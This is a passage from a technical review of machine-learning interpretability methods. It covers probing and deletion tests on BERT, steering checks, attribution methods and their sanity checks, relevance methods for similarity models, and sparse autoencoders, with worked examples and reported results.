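| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes could detect where phrases start, but removing this information did no harm. Probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal across the six properties, although six is a small number for such a comparison.

The finding about phrases applies only to the final layer. In this experiment, BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Removing this information from some middle layers also had an effect. A model may therefore use a property in earlier layers and leave traces of it in later ones.

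Repeated deletion can also remove too much. For grammatical dependencies, such as which word is the subject of a verb, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of the embedding's 768 directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, random deletions reduced accuracy more than targeted ones, so the loss of accuracy was not evidence that BERT used the property.

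Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, calculated from the class averages, and LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Removing dependency information lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while random deletions of the same size lowered it by less than half a point. The results still supported the conclusion that BERT uses dependencies, but the effect was far smaller than the original drop to 7.1% and varied with the removal method.

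Deleting too little is also a problem. Many researchers delete only the single direction that a probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) describes an embedding that stores the same value twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first number, deleting that number disables the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second. Whether the model's accuracy drops depends on which copy the model reads, so the result doesn't show whether the model needs y.

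Jiang found the same thing in networks trained to keep track of a changing state, such as whether a string of bits so far contains an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang deleted one direction, new probes recovered the original accuracy, and on two of the tasks the networks lost less than 5% of their above-chance accuracy. When Jiang instead deleted directions repeatedly, nine of the ten combinations of task and network lost between 78% and 98%, while random deletions of the same size caused losses of at most 4%. The probes had found information that the networks needed, but the standard test of deleting one direction had missed it. In two larger pretrained models, losses on the odd-or-even task were 71% and 89%, with wide variation between training runs.

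Even careful removal leaves some doubt, because these methods erase only what linear probes can read and may also erase properties that tend to occur with the target. Elazar and colleagues checked for the second problem by giving the model the true labels back and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered for most properties, which suggests that losing the target property was enough to explain the drop. The altered embeddings may also be unlike any that the model normally produces, a problem that Grant and colleagues raised about editing activations.

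### Predicting the properties that people list for words

Researchers also use probes to support claims about what knowledge models contain. Psychologists have asked people to list the properties of things, for example that a raven is a bird, and researchers have trained probes to predict these lists from word embeddings. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) argue that success at this task is not good evidence that the embeddings contain the properties. They draw on experiments that Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail in *Prediction is not Explanation*.

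One dataset has 541 nouns and 2,526 properties. A model predicts each noun's properties from its BERT word embedding. The score measures how well the ten highest-ranked predictions match the properties people listed for that noun, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Target of the prediction | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real lists | Embeddings | 0.25 |
| Real lists | The lists themselves | 0.27 |
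| Lists with random categories, such as "fruit" for a raven | Embeddings | 0.23 |
| Random properties, same number per noun | Embeddings | 0.10 |
| Random numbers | Embeddings | 0.01 |

The second row is the most useful control. Even with the answers as its input, the method scored only 0.27, partly because two thirds of the properties belong to only one noun. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum, even though it looks low, and comparing scores between datasets is weak evidence of which kind of knowledge the embeddings hold.

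The other controls support weaker conclusions than Abdelhalim and colleagues draw. They say that random properties scored nearly as high as the real ones, but the random properties scored 0.10, less than half the real ones' 0.25. False categories barely lowered the score, but only some of a noun's roughly 13 properties are categories, so most of each list stayed the same. Scoring the categories separately would have been a stricter test.

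Another dataset contains people's ratings of how strongly words relate to 62 qualities, such as brightness. Predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.74. When Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the quality, the correlation was still 0.71. Correlation therefore cannot distinguish meaningful ratings from nonsense here, though word length is a real property that an embedding might contain. The share of each word's nearest neighbors that the predictions preserve differed more, at 0.56 for the real ratings and 0.30 for the length differences. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the method recovers which words are similar, but not the individual properties that make them similar. All of these experiments used BERT's input layer, which represents words without context, so they are weaker evidence about embeddings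 of whole sentences.

### Probes that pass causal tests, and some that do not

Several papers from 2026 test probes by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to a model's internal state and observing the model's output. Any large change to that state may disrupt the model, so a fair test also adds random directions of the same length for comparison, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does.

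*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 200 questions to find a direction that separates a language model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, then steered the model along it on 617 other questions. Going from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one had an effect of 9.1 percentage points. A random direction had an effect of −0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

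In small evaluations, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that probes could predict whether a model would answer correctly, but none of seven methods for choosing a steering direction produced a consistent improvement.

Such failures can happen because a probe may learn anything correlated with its target in the training data. In the two-number example, suppose that every positive review in the probe's data is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. A sentiment probe with weights (1, 1) then makes no mistakes on that data. But moving an embedding one unit in the probe's direction raises the model's score by only 1.41, compared with 2 for a unit along the sentiment coordinate. The probe also fails on a negative film review, (−1, 1), which it scores as 0.

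Real probes show both problems. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that ordinary probes rely partly on directions that have little effect on a model's output. Restricting probes to directions with a large effect made steering much more successful, and the probes detected the concepts almost as well as before. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones failed on negated statements. The paper therefore gives more weight to a probe's performance on unfamiliar data than to its accuracy on data like its training set.

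The best direction for reading a property need not be the best for changing it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. The direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 on the paper's measure of successful steering, while the average of the directions from four separate probes scored 0.530. A failed steering test along one direction therefore doesn't show that the model does not use the property.

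### What a failed probe does not show

A probe can fail even when the embedding contains the information. In the two-number example, suppose the probe must identify texts that are either positive film reviews or negative restaurant reviews, which are the texts where s and t have the same sign. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly, but a probe that multiplies the two numbers classifies all four correctly. Hewitt and Liang saw a milder case when they probed ELMo for the grammatical links between words. Their simplest probe found 89.0% of the links, and one with two hidden layers found 93.9%, although the larger probe may have memorized some of its answers.

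Too little training data or a poorly chosen score can also make a probe fail, as the maximum of 0.27 on the word-property lists illustrates. A negative result therefore applies only to the type of probe, the layer and the data in the experiment.

Elazar and colleagues wrote that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. One of Jiang's networks is a counterexample, at least for linear probes. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe could tell odd from even only 51.4% of the time (chance is 50%), yet the network still solved the task as well as before.

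## Saliency and attribution: which inputs mattered

A probe shows what a classifier can read from an embedding, but not which parts of the input are responsible for it. Attribution methods give each word, pixel or other feature of the input a score for its contribution to the output. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. The many methods for computing these scores can give conflicting results for the same model and input, even about whether a feature mattered at all.

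### Four methods on one function

Here f(x) is the model's output, x₁ to xₙ are the input features, and b is the baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of those features. For photographs, the baseline is often a black image.

Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes very slightly:

gradientⱼ = ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and measures the drop in output:

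occlusionⱼ = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ replaced by bⱼ)

Shapley values average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch from their baseline values to their real ones:

Shapleyⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

Here S runs over all sets of features that do not contain j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their real values.

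Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

The table shows the calculation of x₁'s scores for f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). By symmetry, x₂ gets the same scores.

| Method | Calculation | Score | What the score measures |
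|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x₁ + x₂ = 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a tiny change has no effect | 0 | Effect of a tiny change in x₁ |
| Occlusion | f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 | 0 | Effect of removing x₁ alone |
| Shapley value | Adding x₁ first raises f by 1, and adding it second raises f by 0 | 0.5 | Average effect of adding x₁ |
| Integrated gradients | The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second | 0.5 | Share of the rise along the line that comes from x₁ |

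All four scores are correct but easy to misread. Removing both inputs lowers f from 1 to 0, so the zeros don't mean that neither input matters. Removing x₁ alone doesn't change f, even though the 0.5 could be mistaken for the size of that effect.

The last two scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), f would equal 1 at the baseline, and both methods would give each input a score of 0. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features have over a million sets, so software for larger inputs has to estimate the values from a sample of sets.

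### What a score cannot show about nearby inputs

Shapley values and integrated gradients share two properties that have helped make them popular. They are complete, meaning that the scores add up to f(x) − f(b). They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that scores from complete and linear methods can be useless for predicting how the model's output responds to small changes in a feature.

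The score a complete attribution method gives a feature doesn't determine how the output responds to a small change in that feature. Suppose two models each have a single feature x, with baseline 0 and input 1. The first computes f(x) = x. The second computes 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. A complete method's scores sum to the difference between those outputs, so the feature gets a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

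Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's problem as a statistical test. The user sees only the score and must decide which of two behaviors the model has near x, such as rising or falling as the feature increases. Specificity is the probability of recognizing the first behavior, and sensitivity is the probability of recognizing the second, each for the least favorable model. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method:

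specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behavior near x with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere, as moderately large ReLU networks can. One can then leave the model unchanged near x and change it farther away to give the score any desired value.

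The theorem covers the worst case, so the scores might still be informative for networks produced by training. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including the gradient, did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image test was hard, though, because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, and a single pixel usually has little effect.

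The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, all of these methods describe it correctly. The gradient is also exempt because it is not complete, and it reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. One can also skip attribution and run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of checking whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms.

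When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models may rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable across the models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features without ties. An analyst who wants the same ranking each time the model is retrained must therefore accept some ties or some errors.

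### Randomizing the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which does not use the model at all. To test whether saliency methods depend on the model, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the weights are replaced.

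Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from the gradient and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same maps even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients maps still showed the object's outline, but the rank correlation between their signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

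Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could explain guided backpropagation's failure. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it. They combined two photographs into each image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network on labels that depended on only one of the two objects. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so its maps can depend on what the network has learned.

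Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections to the randomization test. First, random noise passes it easily, because two unrelated noisy maps have little in common. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) had suggested that random weights may make gradients noisier. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, so a correct map will give the lake a low score both before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method scored highest, guided backpropagation found influential regions better than the gradient or integrated gradients did, the reverse of their order in the randomization test.

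Recent papers still use the randomization test, often with caveats. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among several, and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between SplitLRP maps from before and after randomization. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the output of the fully randomized network no longer depended on the image regions, so two methods gave every region the same score. They got a similarity of 0, the best possible value, only by convention.

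The result of a randomization test can also depend on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a medical image classifier that produces its own explanation map. After full randomization, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the highest-scoring tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity alone would suggest a clear failure. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting network, also compares each map with the input to catch methods that mostly reproduce it.

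The test is better for rejecting methods than for ranking them. A method whose maps stay the same on every task, whatever the weights, cannot explain the model. But a larger change does not mean a better explanation, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a method can pass the test and still be uninformative.

### Missing features and unfamiliar inputs

Occlusion and Shapley values both require running the model on inputs with missing features. A network trained on whole photographs may react to the gray patch rather than to the loss of what was there, and the same problem arises when words are deleted from text.

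Hooker and colleagues introduced a test called remove and retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It replaces the highest-scoring pixels of every image with a constant value, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with these gaps, a fall in accuracy indicates that the missing pixels carried useful information.

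Some popular methods did badly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing pixels selected using integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until 70% of the pixels were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly. Its comparison of eight methods, at five levels of removal with three runs each, required 120 rounds of training, so the test was impractical on the much larger ImageNet.

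Unchanged accuracy after retraining is hard to interpret. If x₁ and x₂ always occur together, a network retrained without x₁ can use x₂ instead. The 2018 paper notes that accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set is removed. The retrained network is also a different model, which may learn to use features that the original ignored. ROAR measures how much useful information remains in the data, so it gives only indirect evidence about the original model.

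The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a method removes a cat-shaped set of pixels, the new network can learn to recognize the hole by its shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that this leakage can badly distort ROAR's results. It proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which fills the holes by noisy interpolation to make them harder to detect. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this repair relies on properties of images and does not carry over to other data.

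Both tests are also biased toward blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). An early sign of this came from the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiments, where one method matched the best results once its maps were smoothed.

Features with strongly negative scores, which count against the predicted class, cause another difficulty. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so these negative features stay until last and the new network can learn from them. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) removes the lowest-scoring features first to address this. It adds that a flawed version of the test may still be useful when read together with others.

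Madsen, Reddy and Chandar instead used masked fine-tuning to make the original text model familiar with gaps in its input. One round of training is then enough to test every attribution method, and the tests apply to the same model that people use. However, an existing model has to be fine-tuned first, and the explanations then describe the fine-tuned version. Steerling-8B does not need this extra step because Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs included masking in its main training.

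Redundancy remains a problem with masking. When either "excellent" or "superb" is enough for the prediction, single-word occlusion assigns zero attribution to both.

### When the output is a similarity between two embeddings

The methods so far explain an output that depends on one input. A search engine's similarity score depends on two, a query and a document. Scoring each query word while holding the document fixed would not show which document words it matched.

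Suppose that each text has two words and that its embedding is the sum of its word vectors. The dot product of the embeddings is then:

(a₁ + a₂)·(b₁ + b₂) = a₁·b₁ + a₁·b₂ + a₂·b₁ + a₂·b₂

If a₁ matches b₁ and a₂ matches b₂, the four terms might be 1, 0, 0 and 1. If a₁ matches b₂ and a₂ matches b₁, they might be 0, 1, 1 and 0. Every word contributes a total of 1 in both cases, so only scores for pairs of words distinguish the cases. In a real encoder, many layers of computation separate the words from the embedding, so calculating the pair scores takes more work.

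#### BiLRP

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced a method called BiLRP. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with one output number and works backward through the network. At each layer, LRP divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to their contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ] Rₖ

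Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight connecting it to neuron k in the layer above, and Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k. The sum in the denominator covers all neurons that feed into k. Eberle and colleagues got better explanations by emphasizing positive weights.

BiLRP runs this procedure separately for each number in the two embeddings. For embedding number m, the result is a relevance Rᵢₘ for every feature i of the first input, and R′ⱼₘ for every feature j of the second. BiLRP multiplies the two and adds up the products over all the embedding numbers:

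score for the pair (i, j) = Σₘ Rᵢₘ R′ⱼₘ

If each embedding has 768 numbers, computing the pair scores for two texts takes 2 × 768 = 1,536 backward passes. In ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added at each neuron), the pair scores add up exactly to the dot product.

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted BiLRP to transformers by treating the attention weights and normalization factors as constants during the backward pass. To test it, they fine-tuned a BERT model to count the matching nouns in two sentences, so they knew which word pairs should matter. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct pairs. Comparing the token embeddings directly reached 0.67, and a method based on plain second derivatives reached 0.62. The test relies on the model actually counting matching nouns. This is plausible, because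 its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new data, but a model could get similar results partly by other means.

#### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to encoders that process two texts with the same network. For texts a and b, they choose reference inputs r and q made of padding tokens, which carry no content. They start from the expression:

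f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, q) + f(r, q)

This expression keeps only the part of the score that comes from the two texts acting together. Neither text affects the other's embedding, so the method can process them separately. For each text, it moves in small steps from the reference to the real input. At every step it computes the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of each embedding number with respect to each input number. The average of these tables is the integrated Jacobian, J. The score for input number i of the first text and input number j of the second is:

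Aᵢⱼ = (a − r)ᵢ (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ (b − q)ⱼ

Each token consists of many input numbers, so the last step is to add up the scores for each pair of tokens.

The scores add up to the four-term expression, apart from a numerical error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. To make them add up to the similarity itself, Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's embedding from every embedding. The reference then becomes the zero vector, so the last three terms vanish. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, so they use the dot product instead.

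These changes alter the similarities, so the encoder needs fine-tuning. Using cosine similarity, the best adjusted model achieved a rank correlation of 85.9 (out of 100) with the benchmark's similarity labels, compared with 87.6 for the standard version. Using the dot product, which is what the attributions explain, the adjusted model scored 82.6.

The exact sum also let Möller and colleagues check how much a short list of top pairs leaves out. The top 5% of token pairs accounted for 77% of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. They had to include at least 78% of the pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5%. A heat map that highlights a few strong matches can therefore explain the score poorly.

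*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, without changing the models. The scores then add up to the similarity only approximately, and only if comparisons with the references (a black image and padding tokens) give values near zero. An analyst can run those comparisons to check this.

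For objects mentioned in a caption, the highest-scoring image patch fell inside the object's marked box in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the next best method. These results depend partly on the model itself. If CLIP recognizes a snowboard by the snow around it, a faithful explanation should highlight the snow, even though it lies outside the box. About half of the cases where most of the positive score lay outside the box involved objects that usually appear in the same kind of scene.

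Moeller and colleagues also ran a test that avoids unnatural inputs. In 100 captions, they replaced one object with a different but plausible one, which made the caption wrong. The similarity between caption and image fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the score linking the replaced word to the original object's location in the image. On a larger set of automatically generated captions, the figures were 89.1% and 74.1%.

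Both papers on integrated Jacobians mostly attribute similarity to a layer inside the encoder instead of to the input words or pixels, because this takes much less computation. For one text encoder, 50 integration steps reduced the average error at the ninth layer to 0.005, while the error at the layers nearest the input had not started to converge after 2,500 steps. But by the ninth layer, the vector at each position also contains information from the surrounding words, so a score labeled "coffee" may partly reflect those words.

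## Sparse autoencoders: features recovered from a finished embedding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists what an embedding contains without requiring the analyst to name the properties in advance. An engineer trains it on a large collection of embeddings from a finished encoder, and it learns a dictionary of directions, called features, so that adding up a few of them nearly rebuilds each embedding. The analyst then works out what each feature stands for. By contrast, a probe can test only for a property the analyst has already named, and attribution scores parts of the input without listing what the embedding contains.

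### The encoder, the dictionary and the loss

Let h be an embedding with d numbers, and let m be the number of features, which is usually much larger than d. The SAE has its own small encoder, which turns h into m activations, and a decoder, which turns the activations back into an embedding:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the activation zⱼ is the amount of direction j that goes into the rebuilt embedding ĥ. *Latent Terms* (2026), which extracts features from search encoders, gives the usual training loss:

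L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The training loss has two parts. The first is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most activations to zero. Some designs replace this penalty with a hard rule. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

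The earlier superposition example, with three directions 120 degrees apart, shows why sparsity matters. Suppose the embedding is exactly the first direction. The activations (1, 0, 0) rebuild it, but so do (2, 1, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty favors the first set, whose activations sum to 1 instead of 4.

Sparsity can also favor the wrong features. Suppose two properties have perpendicular directions and always occur together, giving the embedding (1, 1). Reconstructing it from the two true features takes activations that sum to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs an activation of only 1.41, so the loss is lower with the merged feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists merging among the known failures of SAEs. A concept can also split across several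 features, and a general feature can stay inactive on inputs that a more specific feature covers.

### Labels, and three claims about a feature

Training produces features that are numbered but not labeled. To label a feature, software typically collects texts that strongly activate it and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. To check the label, a language model uses it to predict which texts in a new set activate the feature. The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

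Someone who explains an embedding with a labeled feature could be claiming that the feature helps rebuild the embedding, that the label describes when the feature is active, or that the model uses the feature to compute its output. Each claim needs its own evidence. A feature can reduce the reconstruction error even if the texts that activate it have nothing in common. In the two-number encoder from the discussion of probes, a topic feature would help rebuild every embedding, and the label "about films" would perfectly describe when it is active, but the sentiment classifier ignores it.

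### Features of a search encoder

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on embeddings of about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from SimLM, an encoder for passage search. The SAEs had 32 times as many features as the embeddings have dimensions.

To test the labels, they sampled 600 passages at random. A human annotator saw the labels and strengths of each passage's active features and had to pick that passage out of ten candidates, the other nine chosen at random. Accuracy was 0.943, compared with 0.1 by chance. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature was labelled "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960". Random passages are rarely about the same subject as the target, so annotators could often succeed from the general topic alone. Candidates with SimLM embeddings similar to the target's would have made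 the test harder.

The labels came from an SAE with an average of 32 active features per embedding, which Park and colleagues chose because its features were the most coherent. In one test, a language model had to find the odd one out among nine passages that strongly activate a feature and one that does not. It succeeded 85.9% of the time for this SAE and 76.4% for one with 128 active features. But the SAE with more coherent features rebuilt the embeddings less accurately. When Park and colleagues ran searches with the rebuilt embeddings, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage) fell from 0.411 with the original embeddings to 0.328 with 32 active features and 0.371 with 128. The information lost with 32 active features therefore matters for ranking, even though annotators could identify passages without it.

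Annotators also predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query, and were right more than 90% of the time in all three versions of the task. In one version, SimLM had left the passage marked as relevant out of its top 1,000 but included the unmarked one. An annotator who picked the better answer would usually have been wrong, yet accuracy was 92.1%. This suggests the labels help people predict what SimLM does, including its mistakes, though it doesn't show which features caused them.

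A list of the features that a query and a passage share can also leave out part of the score. The dot product of two rebuilt embeddings has a term for every pair of active features, including pairs of different features whose directions are not perpendicular. For example, if the query's embedding is the first of the three directions 120 degrees apart and the passage's is the second, they share no feature, but their dot product is −0.5.

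One solution is to compute the score from the shared features alone. Park and colleagues built a search engine that treats features like words in an index, so that a passage scores higher if it strongly shares rare features with the query. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.368, compared with 0.183 for BM25, a standard word-matching method. This engine computes with the features, so it meets the test for intrinsic methods, but it is a different search engine from SimLM.

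The ordinary loss also treats all reconstruction errors alike, whether or not they affect a ranking. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) therefore adds a term to the loss that preserves the relation between queries and documents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies medical search, trains the SAE both to rebuild embeddings and to match queries to their relevant documents. Training for relevance may make the features more useful, but it may also make them a less accurate account of the original encoder, since the SAE can learn to match queries to documents that the encoder would have missed.

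### Meaning that the embedding does not make explicit

An SAE can only find what its input expresses clearly enough. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xetrieval* that aspects of a document's meaning, such as its main message or possible uses, may influence its search score without being explicit enough in the embedding for an SAE to recover.

Their method has a language model write a summary of each training document, a description of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers about it. The search encoder embeds these texts. Small networks called elicitors learn to predict these embeddings from the embedding of the original document, so new documents don't need generated text. An SAE trained on all of these embeddings and on query embeddings supplies the features. The explanation of a score lists the features active in both the query embedding and either the document's own embedding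 or an elicited one.

One example pairs a question about Marx's account of profit with a passage about surplus value. An ordinary SAE found two shared features, "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval found three that were more specific, including "Surplus value and capitalist profit". However, that feature was active only in the elicited embeddings, and the encoder had computed the pair's score from the original embeddings.

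An elicitor's only input is the original embedding, so it may be making information that was already there easier to access. But it could also have learned what documents of a certain kind are usually for, and add that purpose whether or not the encoder represented it for this document. The same doubt applies to any powerful probe.

Cai and colleagues therefore tested the features on the original embedding. They removed its components in the directions of the shared features and recomputed its similarity to the query. The similarity fell on all seven datasets, and on average it fell further than when they removed the same number of features found by an ordinary SAE. Removing features that were active only in the document raised the similarity.

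This is evidence that the score depends on those directions as a group. Some of the drop is expected, because the method picks features that are active in the query, and removing the query's directions from a document tends to lower the dot product between the two. The comparison with the ordinary SAE is more informative, since that method also picks features active in both texts. Neither result shows that an individual label correctly describes what affected the score.

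### Building text embeddings from a language model's features

SAE features can also describe texts directly, rather than explain an existing encoder. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) passes each text through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and applies an SAE to the model's internal state at every token. For each of the 65,536 features, the method keeps the highest activation anywhere in the text. These values form the text's embedding. Most of its coordinates have labels, so a user can keep only those relevant to a question, such as the ones about tone.

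These embeddings did well at finding texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a dense embedding returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE embedding returned a text that kept repeating the same phrase. Across six datasets of 10,000 texts each, SAE embeddings generally matched or beat the alternatives, with a language model judging relevance. They did best on data similar to the SAE's training data. They take more computation than dense embeddings and are not designed to measure overall similarity.

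For this purpose the labels have to be right, but it doesn't matter whether Llama uses the features to produce its own output. Users can also use other methods to check what the features suggest. In the training data of another model, Tulu-3, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then confirmed with new prompts that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character. That conclusion is based on the model's responses, so it would hold even if the features were poor.

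### Testing recovery when the true features are known

Nobody knows the true features in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. To match the data, they trained four SAE designs with 3,200 features each and, where sparsity was adjustable, set a target of 20 active features.

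They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average vector. To measure recovery, they compared each true direction with the most similar direction in the dictionary.

In the easier setting, every feature was equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. In the other setting, a few features were common and most were rare, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

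SAE designs with the same explained variance recovered very different shares of the artificial features, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. TopK's success also shows that the task was possible. However, the artificial features occurred independently of one another, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to the experiments on a real language model.

### Partly random autoencoders on a real model

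For those experiments, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and compared them with versions in which one part stayed random or nearly random. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, the fully trained version should score much higher.

Besides reconstruction and interpretability, they used two other tests. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive reviews, from texts without it, and measures how accurately that feature classifies them. Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to check whether the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The table gives average scores for BatchTopK, with about 160 active features per token.

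| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
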